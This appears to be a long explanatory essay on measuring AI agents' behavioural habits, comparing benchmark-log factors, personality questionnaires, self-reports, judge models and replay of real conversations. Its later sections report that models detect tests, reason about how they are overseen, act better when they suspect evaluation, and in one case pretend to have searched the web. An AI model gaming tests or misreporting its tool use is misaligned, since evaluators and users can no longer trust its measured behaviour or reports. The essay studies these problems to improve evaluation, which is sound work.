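The "responsible" factor rises mostly with LIWC's "clout" score, references to other people, politeness and words of affiliation, and it falls when a model uses "I" or expresses certainty. It doesn't measure whether an agent checks its work or admits its mistakes, which is probably what readers will take "responsible" to mean. If the rewriting agent closed with "We've updated the parser for you. Please let us know if you need anything else, thanks!", its responsibility score would rise, although the message never mentions the ambiguous date. "Collaborative wording" would be a better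 name. "Talkative" is also misleading, because that factor measures the form of sentences and not how much a model writes.

The names of the two action factors are closer to what they measure, but the labels behind them are doubtful. The team compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with one person's on 56 steps, and the agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.30. It was 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and −0.16 for evaluating, which is worse than chance. The person found planning in 11 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B in 22. Stronger models did much better in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, where their agreement with a person was 0.66 to 0.79 for the broad actions, but their task was easier because the quotes were already chosen.

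Random labelling errors would mostly make differences between models harder to detect. Systematic errors are more worrying because they can pass all three tests. If GPT-OSS-120B labels every "Next, I'll..." as planning, a model that often uses this phrase will appear to plan a lot in every task, whether or not it plans more than other models.

Missing reasoning could have a similar effect. The features draw on all the text an agent produced, including any reasoning in the log, and some developers reveal much less of their models' reasoning than others. Almost every OpenAI model scores below average on planfulness, perhaps partly because the logs contain little of their planning. But the open GPT-OSS models also score low, even though anyone who runs them can record their full reasoning. Repeating the analysis with only the messages and tool calls would show how much the missing reasoning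 affects the scores.

The factors were fairly stable when the team repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. The two action factors reappeared every time in almost the same form. The wording factors were less stable, particularly "absolutist", which changed substantially without the software engineering logs.

The results also seem to list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with its release date in the name and once without. On five of the factors the two entries are at most 0.7 standard deviations apart, but on "absolutist" one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. If both entries are the same model, its score on that factor depends mostly on where the logs came from.

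### When the benchmark leaves no choice

Existing logs are limited mainly by their tasks, because most benchmarks are written to leave the model little choice. Dubois and colleagues list missing context and instructions with several valid interpretations among the problems of an agent's environment, and they advise evaluators of capability to deal with such problems first because they can distort the results. That is good advice for measuring capability, but each fix removes a situation in which models might have shown different habits, which makes the logs less useful for a behavioural profile.

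A-B-D's sample has this limitation too. Slightly more than half of its 27,803 logs come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks in which an agent has nobody to ask questions. Customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench include a simulated user but supply far fewer logs. Many logs also come from leaderboard entries, whose submitters may have tuned the prompts to get a high score, which can hide the agents' default behavior.

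Logs from these tasks are good evidence of an agent's working style, such as whether it announces its plans, how much it reads before editing, and how it reacts to an error. They are much weaker evidence of judgement, such as noticing that a request can be read two ways and deciding whether to interrupt the user to ask.

For some habits, existing logs are enough. The engineer with the date parser could learn a good deal about the size of code changes from SWE-bench logs. She would take issues that both agents solved in the same harness and compare how many lines each agent changed on each issue. If one agent typically changes 8 lines where the other changes 60, that is useful evidence about how they would handle her next ticket. The comparison leaves out the harder issues, which only one agent or neither could solve, and she would have to read some of the larger changes to see whether the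 extra lines were needed.

She could also look for tasks that accidentally left agents a real choice. A scanner that finds ambiguous instructions so that evaluators can discard faulty tasks will find these too. She could then label what each agent did and ask experts which outcomes were acceptable. The benchmark's own scores would be of little use, because the grader may have accepted only the interpretation its author intended. If the harness gave the agents nobody to ask, she would learn how they guess, but she would need new runs to find out whether they would rather have asked.

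## Why a model's own description of itself is not enough

A questionnaire is the easiest way to find out whether an agent would rather ask or guess, because it needs no tasks, simulated user or judge model. But the answers are self-reports, which are statements a model makes about its own traits or habits when asked. They help in judging fit only if they match what the model does at work.

### Giving a model a personality test

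Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe how people differ: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short items, such as "Is talkative", each answered on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Agreeing with some items indicates less of a trait, as "Is reserved" does for extraversion, so the scorer replaces an answer $x$ to those items with $6 - x$. The score for a trait is the average over its items after these replacements.

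Inspect Evals' *Personality*, a suite of tests for UK AISI's Inspect framework, includes the BFI and a much longer test called TRAIT. TRAIT has 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, based on items from the BFI and from a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One question is about how to spend time at a country fair. The options are talking to artists at their booths, joining a craft workshop, visiting the best food stalls and watching the main stage. The first two presumably count towards openness.

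The suite's default score is only the percentage of answers in the right format, because a personality test has no wrong answers. A separate metric, `trait_ratio`, gives the trait scores. On 1,600 TRAIT questions in April 2025, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.1% for conscientiousness, 27.8% for neuroticism and 0.49% for psychopathy. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.3%, 15.7% and 0%. Both sets of scores are favorable, but the engineer with the date parser can't tell from them whether either model would mention that 03/04/2025 could mean two different dates.

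### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, make the best case for taking such scores seriously. They gave 18 models the BFI and a 300-item test of the same five traits. To get enough variation to analyse, they gave each model 1,250 versions of every item, combining 50 short biographies ("I blog about salt water aquarium ownership") with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale. They presented every item separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

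They first checked reliability, which is whether the items for one trait rise and fall together. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their sum. If the items vary independently, the item variances add up to the total variance and alpha is 0. If they move together, alpha approaches 1. Reliability averaged above 0.9 for Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions. For PaLM 62B, which did not have that training, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

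Scores on the two Big Five tests also correlated with each other at 0.90 on average for GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, but at about zero for Llama 2 models without instruction training. Prompts that described a character with adjectives at nine levels of intensity could change the scores. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The requested personality also showed in social media posts that four of the models wrote.

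This is good evidence that instruction-trained models can play a described character consistently, but much weaker evidence about their defaults. The variation came largely from the biographies, which were the same in both tests. The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that GPT-4o gives similar answers on two tests when it plays the aquarium blogger, not that GPT-4o differs from other models in a stable way. Some further checks compared a model's claim to be agreeable with its claim not to be aggressive, both of which are self-reports. The posts are real behaviour, but the prompt specified the personality they expressed, so in Cronbach's terms they are closer to maximum than to typical performance.

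The traits themselves may not carry over from people to models either. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found that the dimensions underlying models' answers to human questionnaires were largely arbitrary and very different from those underlying people's answers. A model's average score on the extraversion items may therefore not measure any single trait.

### How much the answers move

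*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's answers depend on how the questionnaire is presented. Their framework, PERSIST, covers 25 open models and more than two million responses. In the main experiment, they asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, in 250 different orders, with random sampling turned off. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

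If a model answers a question with a 4 in 90% of the orders and a 5 in the other 10%, its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. That much variation in one answer is tolerable, and averaging eight such answers would reduce it to about 0.1 if they varied independently. But a change of order may push several answers in the same direction. Smaller models also often varied much more.

Rewording the questions made the four largest models in that comparison less consistent. Letting models reason before they answered also reduced consistency, perhaps because they produced different justifications in different runs. Tosato and colleagues also adapted the items to language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Models answered the adapted items no more consistently, so wording meant for humans is probably not the main cause of the inconsistency.

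Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. That claim goes well beyond their data, which are questionnaire answers. An evaluator can also easily remove the effect of question order by starting a new conversation for every item, because order matters only if the model can see its earlier answers. Averaging over several wordings helps too. Instability is therefore manageable, but a model that gives the same wrong answer about itself every time is much harder to deal with.

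### Comparing the answers with behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In a test of sycophancy, the model answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again after seeing a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

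Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user.

The 52% figure measures resemblance to people as well as the accuracy of self-reports. If models that called themselves agreeable reliably gave in less often, the questionnaire would predict their behaviour, but the study would count the link as a mismatch. The analysis also looks for links between traits and behaviour within each model, across different prompts and settings, so it has little variation to work with when a model's answers are very steady. Some larger models did better, with links matching the human direction 68% of the time for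 GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. The study can't show whether the newer models of 2026 have continued this trend.

Card games are also far from ordinary use. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used everyday requests instead. (Woojung Song, the first author, also led the work on AgentHabit.) Their 104 requests came from real conversations with chatbots and from advice forums, and each had five possible responses. Human raters had already established which responses went with which traits and values. For eight open models, the team calculated how probable each response was and scored a trait or value $c$ as

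$$A_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \bar{\ell}_{c,i}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of requests with at least one response that expresses $c$, and $\bar{\ell}_{c,i}$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to such responses on the $i$-th of those requests. A model that favours agreeable responses gets a high score for agreeableness without having to describe itself.

When a model answered two questionnaires on the same traits or values, both ranked them similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. But the questionnaire results correlated only weakly with the probabilities the model gave to possible responses, with averages of 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of these responses they identified with, so the responses are a reasonable standard of comparison. The models had to be scored on responses someone else had written, though, and a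 ranking of only five traits is noisy. Correlations for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

The study also suggests that the high reliability of questionnaire answers may partly reflect models' skill at recognising what an item measures. An item about having "a forgiving nature" plainly concerns agreeableness, so a model can give the answer that suits a helpful assistant. Models were good at identifying what questionnaire items measured but very poor at doing so for the everyday responses. The team then rewrote the items to hide the cues, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the change, the traits explained 24% of the variation in BFI answers, down from 49%, while agreement with the response probabilities rose.

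### A questionnaire written for language models

Models may be able to describe themselves accurately, but not in the terms of human questionnaires, such as moods and parties. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 direct statements produced five factors, all with an alpha of at least 0.93, and models gave nearly the same profile from one set of runs to another.

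Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts. Three judge models rated every response, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human and judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts, structures, engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
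| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles, offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the ratings limits the highest possible correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor, which is still far above 0.09. On guardedness, the factor people rated most reliably, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

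Verbosity did better, though its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. If the true correlation were 0.40, a study would need about 50 models to have a good chance of detecting it. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). The behavioural evidence comes from only 20 chat prompts, so it is weak evidence of how agents work with tools.

Contreras also wrote 60 scenario questions about the same habits as the direct statements. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. So if the BFI, which uses statements, and TRAIT, which uses scenarios, give different results, the format may be the reason.

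Judge models can make self-reports look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Anyone who checks a questionnaire against a judge model should also have people rate some of the same responses.

### Self-reports and recorded work

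Two larger sets of runs let us compare models' descriptions of themselves with what they do on longer tasks. In AgentHabit, Song and colleagues asked 14 models one multiple-choice question for each of its 23 behavioural axes, such as how the model responds when a user's requirements conflict. They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled, then compared each model's most frequent answer with its most common behaviour in the runs.

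The models' descriptions of themselves matched their measured behavior on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for random guesses. A model that knew its own habits on 26% of the axes and guessed on the rest would do equally well. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate, with 16 of 23 axes correct (69.6%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, with 8 (34.8%). Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Qwen 3.7 Flash did better than Qwen 3.7 Max, and the smallest Gemma model did better than the two larger ones.

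Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. Most models' profiles resemble one another, so someone who always named the most common behaviour among all models would often be right. If that person scored 50% or more, the self-reports would add little to what is already known about language models in general. But the measure is harsh when a model has no dominant habit. A model that asks in 51% of runs and guesses in 49% gets no credit for answering "guess".

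With A-B-D, which derives traits from existing benchmark logs, the agreement between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour was even weaker. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* matched four of its six factors to Big Five traits and compared the factor scores with the models' own BFI scores. Extraversion correlated with the "energetic" factor at 0.07, conscientiousness with "planful" at 0.12, and agreeableness with "responsible" at −0.20. None of these correlations was statistically significant. In people, matched traits and behaviours correlate at around 0.30.

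The contrast with people is less certain than it looks. The p-value of 0.58 for extraversion implies a sample of about 65 models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.31, and this barely includes the human figure. The Big Five traits also correspond only loosely to the log features they are compared with. A model could be agreeable without using the polite wording that raises its "responsible" score. The near-zero correlations are good evidence that a Big Five score won't predict these features of an agent's logs, but weaker evidence that models are wrong about themselves.

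### Asking narrower questions

Self-reports might predict behaviour better if researchers asked more specific questions. "Are you conscientious?" covers too much, while "Do you run the tests before you finish?" has a definite answer. The results give this some support. Answers to AgentHabit's specific questions predicted behaviour better than chance, while the broad traits in A-B-D predicted almost nothing. Verbosity, the easiest to count of Contreras's factors, had the highest correlation. Tosato and colleagues also cite several studies in which models' self-reports tracked their behaviour, including one on habits that models had learned in training.

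But these studies used different models and measured behaviour in different ways. A better test would ask the same models both broad and narrow questions and compare both sets of answers with the same runs. Contreras's items were already fairly specific, and most of the factors still failed. However, averaging many items into a factor may have hidden some accurate answers.

Narrow questions can also make the desirable answer more obvious. Suppose the engineer asks both agents what they do when a ticket doesn't specify the order of day and month: ask, choose an order and say so, or choose one silently. Few models trained to be helpful are likely to pick the last option. Yet in AgentHabit, agents stated their assumption in only about a third of the runs where a fact was missing. An agent also usually has no memory of earlier runs, so its answer may describe how a good assistant should behave.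 The engineer could give it the actual ticket and ask what it would do, but running the ticket would take little more effort.

### Where self-reports help

Self-reports are useful when the description itself matters. If a customer asks an agent whether it will check before deleting files, the customer will probably rely on the answer. An evaluator can collect such claims and compare them with what the agent does in runs, and should count a false claim as a fault even if the behavior would otherwise be acceptable.

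A questionnaire can also show whether a persona prompt changes how a model presents itself. Inspect Evals lets the evaluator tell the model to act as a neurotic assistant and see whether its neuroticism score rises. If the score doesn't move, the prompt probably needs work. Even if it rises, the evaluator still has to test the model's behaviour, because the agreeable persona had little effect on models' sycophancy in the experiments by Han and colleagues.

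Contreras presents the new questionnaire as a research tool for studying how models describe themselves, and advises against using it to choose between models. The answers are most useful to the engineer as claims to check. If the rewriting agent answers that it always reports ambiguous dates, she can give it 20 tickets with ambiguous dates and count how many it reports.

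## Checking that a profile describes the model and not the test

Suppose the engineer gives the rewriting agent those 20 tickets and it reports the ambiguous date in 5 of them. The agent may usually not report its doubts, but the count could also be low because it can't spot most of the dates, because its harness includes an instruction to keep messages short, or because the judge model missed some of the warnings. Chance could also explain the result, since an agent with a true reporting rate of 40% would report 5 or fewer about one time in eight. And if the agent recognised the tickets as a test and behaved unusually well, 5 may overstate how often it normally reports such dates.

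### Limits, harnesses and wording

The controls described earlier, such as fully specified tickets and a direct request to list ambiguous inputs, catch most cases in which an agent fails to do something because it can't. Inability can also make a model look well behaved, so evaluators should be suspicious whenever the weakest models appear to behave best. Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted their responses. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 did so in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not to a principled refusal to game the test. A buyer who took the 17% for honesty might find that the next, more capable version games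 the test more often.

The harness is harder to rule out, because every agent has one. A-B-D subtracts an estimated harness effect, but that works only if a harness affects all models equally. It is better to run each model in each harness. Suppose the patching agent reports doubtful dates in 75% of runs in one harness and 70% in another, while the rewriting agent does so in 10% and 60%. The gap between them is 65 points in the first harness and 10 in the second, so the profile has to name the harness. A team that will use only one harness can test in that one alone, but it should still read the system prompt, since a line such as "be concise" may explain a missing warning.

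Wording can change behaviour even when the request stays the same. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) prompted three models to play ten personas in games with three different stories. It described each persona's behaviour with 16 features, subtracted each story's average, and correlated the persona's profiles between stories. Only five personas kept a positive correlation in all three models, and the most consistent persona's correlation averaged 0.44. Because the personas were assigned, the result is weak evidence about default behaviour, but it's a good reason not to trust a profile from a single phrasing.

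For the date parser, the engineer could write five versions of each ticket that differ in tone, order and irrelevant detail. If the patching agent's reporting rate ranges from 60% to 85% across the versions and the rewriting agent's from 5% to 20%, wording affects how often the agents report but not which one reports more. If the two ranges overlap, she should publish the ranges and not rank the agents.

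### Simulated users and judge models

The comparisons with real people showed that simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too forthcoming. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that used a language model to imitate software tools, provides a simple way to check how realistic a simulation is. The team showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same work, in random order, and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services.

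An evaluator could run the same test on user messages by placing real replies to an agent's questions beside simulated ones. If the simulated replies passed, that would not prove that the simulated users are realistic as a group, because messages that are each believable can still include too few complaints overall.

A judge model has biases, some of which come from its instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score how clearly models showed that they knew they were being tested, with instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt. The rule is reasonable but lowers every rate in the study. This bias does little harm if it affects all models alike, but more if some express themselves more vaguely than others.

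Changing the judge between measurements is worse, because the change can look like a change in the model. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* came with a note that comparisons across judge models weren't strictly calibrated. A reader suspected that switching judges had contributed to a large jump in one result. The author replied that the note was out of date and that the published results all used one judge. The suspicion was still reasonable, and nobody could have settled it from the scores. An evaluator should keep the judge and the rubric fixed, and rescore a set of human-labelled runs whenever either has to change. Using a second judge from another developer on a sample helps reveal favouritism towards a model family.

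### When a model recognises the test

A test of typical performance depends on the subject not performing for an examiner. The supermarket cashiers did perform for one in the timed test, and a model may do the same if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test, whether or not it says so. The evaluator would then record the model's best behaviour as its default.

Models can recognise most tests easily. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from every kind of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This was true of both capability tests, including SWE-bench, and conduct tests. Their reasoning suggested that they relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions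 or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The result shows that GPT-5.2 can find these cues when asked to look for them, but not that it was thinking about them while it worked.

The team searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or checked. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone would oversee or check its work, which the team calls metagaming, in 62% and 76% of test samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. Anthropic's models have shown a similar pattern. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was aware of being evaluated in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models.

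A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have detected the test. Heidari and colleagues searched the internal activity of six open models for a direction that separates tests from ordinary conversations. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", then measured how well it separated real chat messages from benchmark questions. In each model's best layer, a randomly chosen benchmark question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen chat message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times each, a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The strength of the internal signal for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below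 0.19.

Benchmark questions differ from chat messages in style as well as purpose, so the internal signal may partly reflect style. But shifting the models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side made them talk more about being tested, which a difference in style alone would not obviously do. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* also describes Claude Mythos behaving as though it knew it was being tested, with no sign of this in its reasoning.

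### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a test affects a model's profile only if the model acts on that recognition. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* summarizes *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), by UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, as finding that newer open models state their awareness of being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that associate spontaneous statements of this awareness with more refusals.

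This association may arise because a strange or alarming request leads a model both to suspect a test and to refuse, in which case removing the suspicion would not stop the refusal. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity are therefore more informative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content greatly reduced the model's statements about being tested and increased its misaligned behaviour. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, from Microsoft, also found that steering open reasoning models towards or away from awareness of being tested changed their safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models.

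The effect isn't always large. When experimenters inserted statements of test awareness into the reasoning of eight open models, or deleted them, the answers shifted only slightly. The perceived purpose of the test also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

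Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals and misconduct, so how recognising a test affects a model's ordinary habits is largely a guess. It could make a habit more or less frequent. An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may report every doubtful date, while one that recognises a coding benchmark may infer that nobody will answer its questions and ask fewer than it would ask a real engineer.

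To see how large the distortion could be, suppose an agent reports doubtful dates in 60% of runs when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in half of the evaluator's runs, the measured rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.40$$

which is twice what the engineer will see in daily work.

An evaluator should read the model's reasoning for statements that it is being tested and publish how often they appear, but a low rate doesn't rule out that the model recognized the test. A more useful check is to change the cues and see whether the habit changes. The engineer could run each ticket as written, then again with the line "This is a test of your coding ability", and again with "This is a test of how you handle uncertainty". If the agent reports the date in 25%, 27% and 29% of runs, recognizing a test hardly affects this habit, even if the agent does so without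 saying it. If the last figure is 70%, the profile may only describe how the agent behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The check is imperfect because a model may take the added line as a hint about what to do, and an announced test may not affect it the way a suspected one does.

Removing cues that a model is being tested also helps. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a plausible task mattered more than a realistic surrounding scenario. It also found that deleting metacognitive instructions (which tell a model to think about its own thinking) from the system prompt eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable models. So an ordinary ticket in a slightly bare repository is probably better than an implausible ticket surrounded by invented emails.

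### Replaying real conversations

The most thorough remedy is to test models on real conversations instead of invented situations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. On all three of their measures, the rate of evaluation awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, far closer than in traditional tests.

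Researchers used replay to predict how often a model would misbehave after release in 20 categories, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. When the real rate later changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the nine categories of disallowed content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before.

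Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, so the replay software can distort the measurement even when the conversations are real. The team also graded OpenAI's models with an OpenAI model, so outside replication would be valuable.

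The engineer could do the same on a small scale by taking last quarter's tickets, restoring the repository to its state on each ticket's date, and giving both agents the tickets as her colleagues wrote them. This works well for testing whether an agent asks or guesses, because that shows in its first response. It is harder to test how an agent takes criticism this way, because the recorded criticism was of another agent's work.

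Privacy limits what an evaluator can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details first. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, its coding product and conversations with attached files. Those exclusions cover most of the work the engineer cares about. Removing details can also damage the task. If she strips customers' countries from the tickets, she may delete the only clue to whether 03/04/2025 is in March or April.

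Outsiders don't have such logs, but they can use public conversations as a partial substitute. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Replaying old conversations also has limited coverage. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also contain only what people asked the old model to do. If users give a more capable agent bigger jobs, its habits on those jobs won't appear in the replay.

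### Varying one incentive at a time

Replay shows how often a habit occurs in ordinary use but not what causes it. Voudouris and colleagues require a causal explanation before they call a result a measurement. The evaluator has to state which features of the situation are supposed to cause the behaviour, put those features on a scale before running the model, vary them systematically, and map how the probability of the behaviour changes.

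Their example of honesty under pressure would vary the moral justification, urgency and signs of oversight in a conversation. But it scores whether the model gives disallowed advice, so the resulting curve would describe compliance. To measure honesty, an evaluator could keep the same design and count statements the model demonstrably knows to be false.

For the date parser, the engineer might suppose that a close deadline discourages reporting and that a promised review encourages it. With invented results, the rates of reporting could look like this:

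| Deadline in the ticket | No review mentioned | "Dana will review this" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 55% |
| End of the week | 26% | 54% |
| Tonight | 8% | 50% |

The 37% average doesn't describe any of the six situations. The table shows that a deadline matters mainly when the agent has no reason to expect a reviewer, so mentioning a reviewer on urgent tickets would be an easy fix. The difference between the columns also measures how much the agent responds to being watched, which is directly relevant to evaluation awareness. Testing three deadlines is better than testing two because two points can't show whether the response is nonlinear.

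### How many runs are enough

With 50 runs in each cell, the engineer could trust the drop from 30% to 8% but not the one from 30% to 26%. The usual formula for the number of runs per model needed to tell two rates apart is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. Testing at the 5% significance level makes $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference makes $z_{\beta} = 0.84$. For a 20% habit and a 30% habit,

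$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 290$$

With only 20 runs per model, the chance of detecting this difference is about 11%. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. A dozen or so runs each would usually be enough to distinguish the patching agent's 75% from the rewriting agent's 10%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one ticket are not. If a ticket's wording makes the doubtful date easy to overlook, the agent will tend to overlook it every time. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, found that three Llama agents behaved much more similarly on repeated attempts at one task than on different tasks. With $m$ runs per ticket and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same ticket, the evaluator needs more runs by a factor of

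$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$, the correlation between runs on the same ticket, is 0.5, five runs on each of 58 tickets give about as much information as 97 independent runs, even though there are 290 in total. Running 290 different tickets once each would be far better, with a few repeated to estimate $\rho$. Giving both models the same tickets also helps, because a ticket that makes every agent ask raises both models' rates of asking without changing the difference between them.

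Two identical models compared on 23 axes at the 5% level will differ "significantly" on about one of them by luck. Dividing the 5% threshold by 23 removes most of these errors but raises the number of runs needed from 290 to about 565. Choosing the three or four axes that matter to the job before looking at any results takes fewer runs.

### When the model changes

Even an accurate profile goes out of date, sometimes while the model keeps the same name. Williams and colleagues tracked a set of behaviours in ChatGPT and found that the rates of most of them varied more within a single release than from one release to the next, although the largest shifts came with new releases. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain much of the variation within a release, but customers still experience it as changes in the model.

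The engineer should record the model's exact version, the harness, the system prompt and the date, and rerun a small private set of tickets every month. If the rates change by more than chance would explain, she needs a new profile.

A score relative to other models can change even when the model doesn't. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* standardises each feature across the models in its sample, so a model that scores above average for planning may score below average when the sample includes newer models. Voudouris and colleagues make this objection to statistical models that estimate a system's ability from a table of other systems' results. A plain rate, such as the share of runs in which the agent reports a doubtful date, doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

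### Whether there is a trait to measure

A sceptic could accept all these precautions and still object that there is nothing stable to find. Mischel raised this objection about people, citing the low correlations he found between their behaviour in different situations. Psychologists known as situationists took it up and pointed to the influence of trivial circumstances. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, and applies the idea to language models. Critics dispute whether such experiments are sound. The objection is at least as serious for models, because a single sentence in the prompt can change their behaviour so much.

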